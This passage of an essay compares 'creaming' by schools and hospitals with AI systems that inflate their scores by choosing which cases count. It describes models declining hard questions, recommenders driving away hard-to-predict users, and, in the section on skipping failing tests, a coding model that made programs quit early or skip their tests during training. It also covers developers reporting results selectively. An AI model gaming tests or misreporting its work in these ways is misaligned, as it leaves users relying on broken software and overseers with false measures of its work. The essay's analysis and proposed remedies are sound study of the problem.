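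The evidence that this kept pupils away from the test is weaker. When two pupils were suspended together during the testing period, the weaker one was 12 percentage points less likely to take the test, but the sample was so small that chance could explain the difference. Schools whose punishments shifted more at test time had only slightly better scores, and Figlio treats this difference as an upper limit on the effect because those schools may also have used other tricks.

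Strictly, this is omission, since the pupils already belonged to the school. But they missed lessons as well as the test, so it could hurt them in a way that deleting their names from a spreadsheet would not. Figlio is more cautious about reclassifying weak pupils as disabled, which Muller counts as gaming. Testing may also have led schools to notice pupils who really needed special help.

### Absent pupils in England

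In England the usual complaint is that schools keep some pupils away while inspectors visit. The evidence for this is testimony, with no data like Figlio's to support it. MPs raised the matter in 2010, a Cambridge report described it, and in 2020 Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, was still asking for proof. Many of the accounts concern pupils with behavioural problems or special needs, whom a school might want out of the inspectors' sight even if their marks were good. The accounts show at most that some schools tried to look calmer than they were, not how many did.

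Off-rolling is more drastic because the pupil does not come back. Ofsted uses the word when a school, mainly for its own benefit, takes a pupil off its register without a formal permanent exclusion or presses the parents to withdraw the child. Under the inspection rules Ofsted introduced in 2019, a school caught off-rolling was likely to get the lowest grade for leadership.

### Rewarding improvement or counting everyone

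Figlio suggests judging schools by how much their pupils improve, which he expects to be harder to manipulate. In 2002, Florida began to include pupils' progress since the previous year in its school grades. Suppose a weak pupil goes from 20 marks to 30 and a strong one from 80 to 85. If the weak pupil stays at home, the school's average mark rises from 57.5 to 85, but its average improvement falls from 7.5 to 5. A school judged by improvement therefore has a reason to want the weak pupil there.

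Measuring pupils' improvement since last year works like a good risk adjustment, because last year's mark captures much of what makes a pupil easy or hard to teach. It also has the same limit, because a teacher who expects a pupil to make no progress this year, perhaps because of trouble at home, still has a reason to prefer that the pupil miss the test. Improvement is also not the same as the gain from the school's teaching, since most children would learn something in a year anyway.

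Robert Lowe's plan of 1862 dealt with absence by counting absent pupils as failures. In a school with 80 strong pupils, of whom 64 would pass, and 20 weak pupils, of whom 4 would pass, the pass rate is 68% if everyone sits the test. If the weak pupils stay away and the school leaves them out of the calculation, the rate rises to 80%. If they count as failures, it falls to 64%, and keeping home even one pupil who would have passed lowers the rate. But Matthew Arnold's objection still applies, because the rule makes no allowance for how hard the pupils are to teach.

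The two remedies correct different faults, so a government could use both. But when every pupil on the register counts, a school can still raise its score by removing pupils from it, which makes a rule against off-rolling more important.

Hospitals have less scope for creaming if the state counts patients by illness. Dranove and colleagues suggest publishing results for everyone with a given condition, such as a heart attack, instead of everyone who had a given operation. A hospital's figures would then still include patients whom its surgeons had refused. California and Wisconsin published death rates by illness in the 1990s, and they found no robust sign that doctors there changed whom they treated. This is only weak support for the idea, because those reports used less detailed data and the federal government had already published similar ones, so doctors may have largely ignored them.

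## The comparison with AI systems, 2018 to 2026

Writers on AI often borrow examples of gamed targets from public services, but few seem to mention creaming. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, use the example of waiting-time targets in English hospitals in the 2000s. To meet a limit on waits in emergency departments, some hospitals cancelled planned operations to free up staff, kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in corridors and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that 90% of patients waited less than four hours, but only 69% of those surveyed said they had. Thomas and Uminsky argue that AI makes such problems more likely because training adjusts a model to do as well as possible on some measure, so the measure is a target from the start.

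The ambulance queues come closest to creaming, but the hospitals did treat those patients in the end.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, open with an example in which universities reject their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and rise in the rankings. That is almost the reverse of creaming, but the paper's formal definition covers creaming too. Under that definition, a proxy is hackable if it ranks one way of behaving above another and the true goal ranks them in the opposite order. The job centre's score is hackable in this sense only when hard cases gain more from help than easy ones.

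*Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics* (Wang, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the word "creaming". It starts from the study of heart surgery by Dranove and colleagues and works out mathematically how a hospital would respond to different ways of scoring it. The paper addresses machine learning researchers, but its main example is hospitals. Surgeons or hospitals that avoid risky patients also appear in lists of examples of Goodhart's law, such as those in an explainer from TDWI (2026) and a sample answer printed in *Escaping the Mode Lottery* (2026).

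### When an AI system can cream

A surgeon can cream because he has a say in who gets the operation. An AI system can do so only if its behaviour affects which cases count towards its score. A model can't cream if it learns from a fixed set of X-rays and its developer scores it on every X-ray in a fixed test set. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) makes the same point about models that learn from examples drawn independently of their predictions, which have no incentive to change the mix of cases because their predictions don't affect it.

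Outside that setting, a system might decline cases, influence which ones arrive, write its own, or remove some afterwards.

### Declining hard questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It has a 90% chance of getting each of 60 easy ones right and a 30% chance on each of 40 hard ones. If it answers them all, it gets 54 + 12 = 66 right. If it answers only the easy ones, its accuracy rises to 90%, although it now gives 12 fewer right answers. Its coverage, the share of all assigned cases that it attempts or answers, is then 60%. The two figures belong together:

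**share of all questions answered correctly = coverage × accuracy on answered questions**

| Questions answered | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy on answered questions | Right answers minus wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 100% | 66 | 34 | 66% | 32 |
| The 60 easy ones | 60% | 54 | 6 | 90% | 48 |
| Ten of the easy ones | 10% | 9 | 1 | 90% | 8 |

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained models to decline some questions. A model earned 1 point for a right answer, nothing for "I don't know", and lost λ points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, it can expect p − λ(1 − p) points from answering, which is better than declining only when p is above λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and about 95% with a penalty of 20.

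Researchers tested penalties for wrong answers on a small language model, using logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, the model answered nearly everything and got about 15% wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only 5–10% of the easy ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything.

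Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a larger model on difficult problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Increasing the penalty from 0 to 10 raised the model's accuracy on answered questions from 88.6% to 95.8%. But the model declined 34% of the problems, so the share of all problems it got right fell to about 63%. A penalty of 1 gave a much better trade-off. The model still got 87.6% of all problems right, and its wrong answers fell from 11.4% to 6.25%.

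Training can therefore lead a model to avoid hard questions, as a surgeon might avoid hard cases. The researchers intended this, though, and their reward still favored answering any question the model would probably get right. A reward based only on accuracy on answered questions would favor answering only those the model was most likely to get right. Wang and colleagues prove the equivalent for hospitals. A hospital rewarded for the average result of the patients it treats does best by treating only the type of patient with the best expected result.

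Leading models of 2025 had the opposite fault of answering too often. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 of them questions in mathematics, medicine and science, told them the penalty for a wrong answer and let them decline. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one. This is because their usual training gives no points for either a wrong answer or a missing one, so a guess can't lower the score.

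The high accuracy and low coverage typical of creaming can also arise without any choice of easy cases. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 test questions, the share with a usable answer fell from 90% to 10.9%, while accuracy on those answers rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. The model's responses had grown until they hit a length limit, which probably cut many of them off before the final line, where the answer belonged. The higher accuracy rests on only about 35 answers, and on a smaller test set accuracy fell.

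### Changing who arrives

A system that recommends news articles can get better at predicting clicks by learning more about its users or by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues use the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. They point out that the incentive to cause such a shift may exist without affecting what a system learns, because its training may never connect its recommendations with later changes in its audience.

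They tested whether a different training method would make that connection. In one test, a program had to predict two random numbers that averaged zero, so zero was the best guess for both. But a guess above 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Programs with ordinary training almost never exploited this, but they often did under population-based training, which runs many programs side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A program that had made its later predictions easier was more likely to be kept.

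The researchers then simulated a news site whose users came back more often if they liked the top article and less often if they didn't. Across 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and it changed the mix of users faster. Above 60% accuracy, it also changed the mix more than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. The audience typically ended up consisting of a single type of user.

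The simulation makes creaming by a real recommender plausible but does not demonstrate it. Krueger and colleagues built it so that users would drift away. They measured how much the audience changed, but not whether the users who left were the hardest to predict.

### Setting one's own problems

Some developers let a model write its own training tasks. A "proposer" writes the tasks and a "solver", often a copy of the same model, attempts them. If the proposer were rewarded whenever the solver succeeded, it would earn the most reward by posing trivial tasks.

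Designers therefore withhold the reward for tasks that are too easy. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), the proposer earns 1 point for a question if some but not all of the solver's answers agree, and nothing otherwise. Full agreement suggests that the question was too easy, and no agreement suggests that it was too hard. An almost trivial question can still earn the full point if a single answer differs from the rest. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common alternative, a reward equal to 1 minus the solver's success rate, provided the solver succeeds sometimes but not always. A task that the solver gets right in seven of eight attempts then earns 0.125, and one that it gets right once in eight earns 0.875.

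*Survive or Collapse* (2026) tested training without a filter on incoming tasks. The solver had to predict the output of short programs in two programming languages, and the researchers ran seven combinations of rewards and filter settings for each language. Removing the filter made training collapse permanently, whatever the reward. Control over the task pool therefore matters a great deal here, but a proposer can ruin training without making its tasks easier. Creaming by this route remains hypothetical on this evidence, although designers take the risk seriously enough to guard against it.

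### Skipping failing tests

Programmers check software with automatic tests, and an AI system that writes code can often edit those tests. If a program passes 15 of its 20 tests and the system deletes the five that fail, the pass rate rises from 75% to 100%, but the program still has the same faults. Deleting the failing tests is omission because they were already in the pool.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on coding tasks had learned to make programs quit early or skip their tests instead of writing code that worked. The person who asked for the software may then rely on it without knowing what is broken.

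### Selection by developers

A developer can make a model look better by publishing its score on only part of a benchmark, even if the model answered every question. The problem is then in the developer's reporting, so changing the model's training would not fix it.

Publishing successes without the number of attempts has a similar effect. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presented new results by an unreleased model. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that the company put the cost at less than $2,000 per problem but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without success. That number matters because if the model had tried 100 problems at $2,000 each and solved ten, the real cost per solution would have been $20,000.

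OpenAI did give the number of attempts when it published a much larger set of results in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model produced results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems, or 9%. By OpenAI's count, 63% of the 372 were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried. Leech and colleagues call this "insanely impressive", but note that the rate was well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. They could make that comparison only because the number of attempts was known, though differences in the problems' difficulty may explain part of the gap.

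A correct proof is just as valuable to mathematicians however many other problems the model failed to solve. The number of attempts matters for estimating how likely the model is to solve the next problem, or what that will cost.

### How far the analogy holds

Surgeons know which patients they avoid, and many have said in surveys that published death rates made them more reluctant to operate. A model can show the same pattern without any such motive. In the experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the pattern appeared simply because programs that changed their own inputs were more likely to be kept.

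A system's lack of motive makes no difference to the person whose case it declines or to a reader misled by its score, but it does affect what happens when the rules change. A surgeon can respond to a new scoring rule as soon as he hears of it and trusts it. The 11 models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested barely responded when told about a penalty, whereas smaller models changed a great deal when trained with it. A developer is more like the surgeon than a model is, because it knows which results it leaves out and has a reputation to protect.

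Declining a case can also be the right decision, so low coverage alone is not evidence of harm. A surgeon should refuse to operate if the operation is more likely to harm the patient than to help, and a wrong answer about a drug dose may be worse than none. In the example of the 100 questions, if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should decline the hard questions. Its right answers minus its wrong ones then come to 48, compared with 32 if it answers everything.

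The harm done by declining a hard case depends largely on whether someone else takes it. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) cites a study which found that after New York published its report cards, more of the state's high-risk patients went to the Cleveland Clinic, in Ohio, for heart surgery. Mohamadi and colleagues did something similar with models, passing each declined question to a model trained with a lower penalty. On MATH this gave 90.0% accuracy, compared with 88.6% for the model trained without a penalty, and took an average of 1.58 attempts per question. A user who gets "I don't know" and has nobody else to ask is worse off.

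Creaming should also be easier to detect in a model than in a surgeon, because a developer can give the model the questions it declined and require an answer, while a state cannot make surgeons operate on patients they refused just to see how those patients would have done. Sahoo and Shenk suggest a similar check for their legal model, retesting it with a higher length limit.

### Which remedies carry over

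The simplest remedy is to let someone other than the developer choose the cases. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, which gave entrants a week to solve ten unpublished problems from the mathematicians' own research. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran a model on all ten. OpenAI's chief scientist first said that the model had solved six, then lowered this to at least five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 'Impossible' Math Problems*. OpenAI could not have improved that figure by picking easier problems. But ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, as ten operations would be for a surgeon. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20% to 80%. A developer can also stay silent after a bad result unless it has promised in advance to publish.

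Reporting coverage next to accuracy takes little effort, and it would expose the model in the table that answers only ten easy questions. To judge whether the model declined the right questions, a reader also needs to know its accuracy on those questions when it has to answer them.

Counting unattempted cases as failures worked well in theory for absent pupils, but it rewards models for guessing. The model in the example scores 66% under this rule if it answers everything and 54% if it declines the hard questions. Mohamadi and colleagues were trying to stop this kind of guessing. A penalty for wrong answers removes the incentive to guess, provided the penalty roughly matches the harm a wrong answer does. In the example, the model scores higher by declining the hard questions if the penalty is above about 0.43 points, and by declining the easy ones too if it is above 9.

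Scores based on gain are the most ambitious remedy, but Wang and colleagues show that their effect depends on how the gain is counted. They used records of 300 horses with colic to estimate how each would do with and without surgery, and treated those estimates as the truth. They then worked out which horses a vet would operate on under different scores. A score based on the average result of the treated horses produced no benefit compared with treating none. Scoring the total gain of the treated horses produced all of the possible benefit, while scoring their average gain produced only about 5% of it, because the vet did best by treating only the horses that gained most.

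That last result assumed that whoever set the score knew how each horse would do without surgery. When they knew only the average for all horses, the benefit fell to about two-thirds of the maximum. In similar data on 7,264 stroke patients, knowing only the average led to a worse result than giving nobody the extra treatment.

To estimate gains from an AI system, an evaluator would need to know how well people do the same tasks without it, perhaps by using a lottery to decide who gets access, as in the job training experiment. The difference between average and total gain would matter more than it did in that experiment, because a job centre has a fixed number of places to fill, while a model can take on as many cases as its owner will pay for. A score based on average gain would therefore reward the model for declining all but the few cases it helps most.
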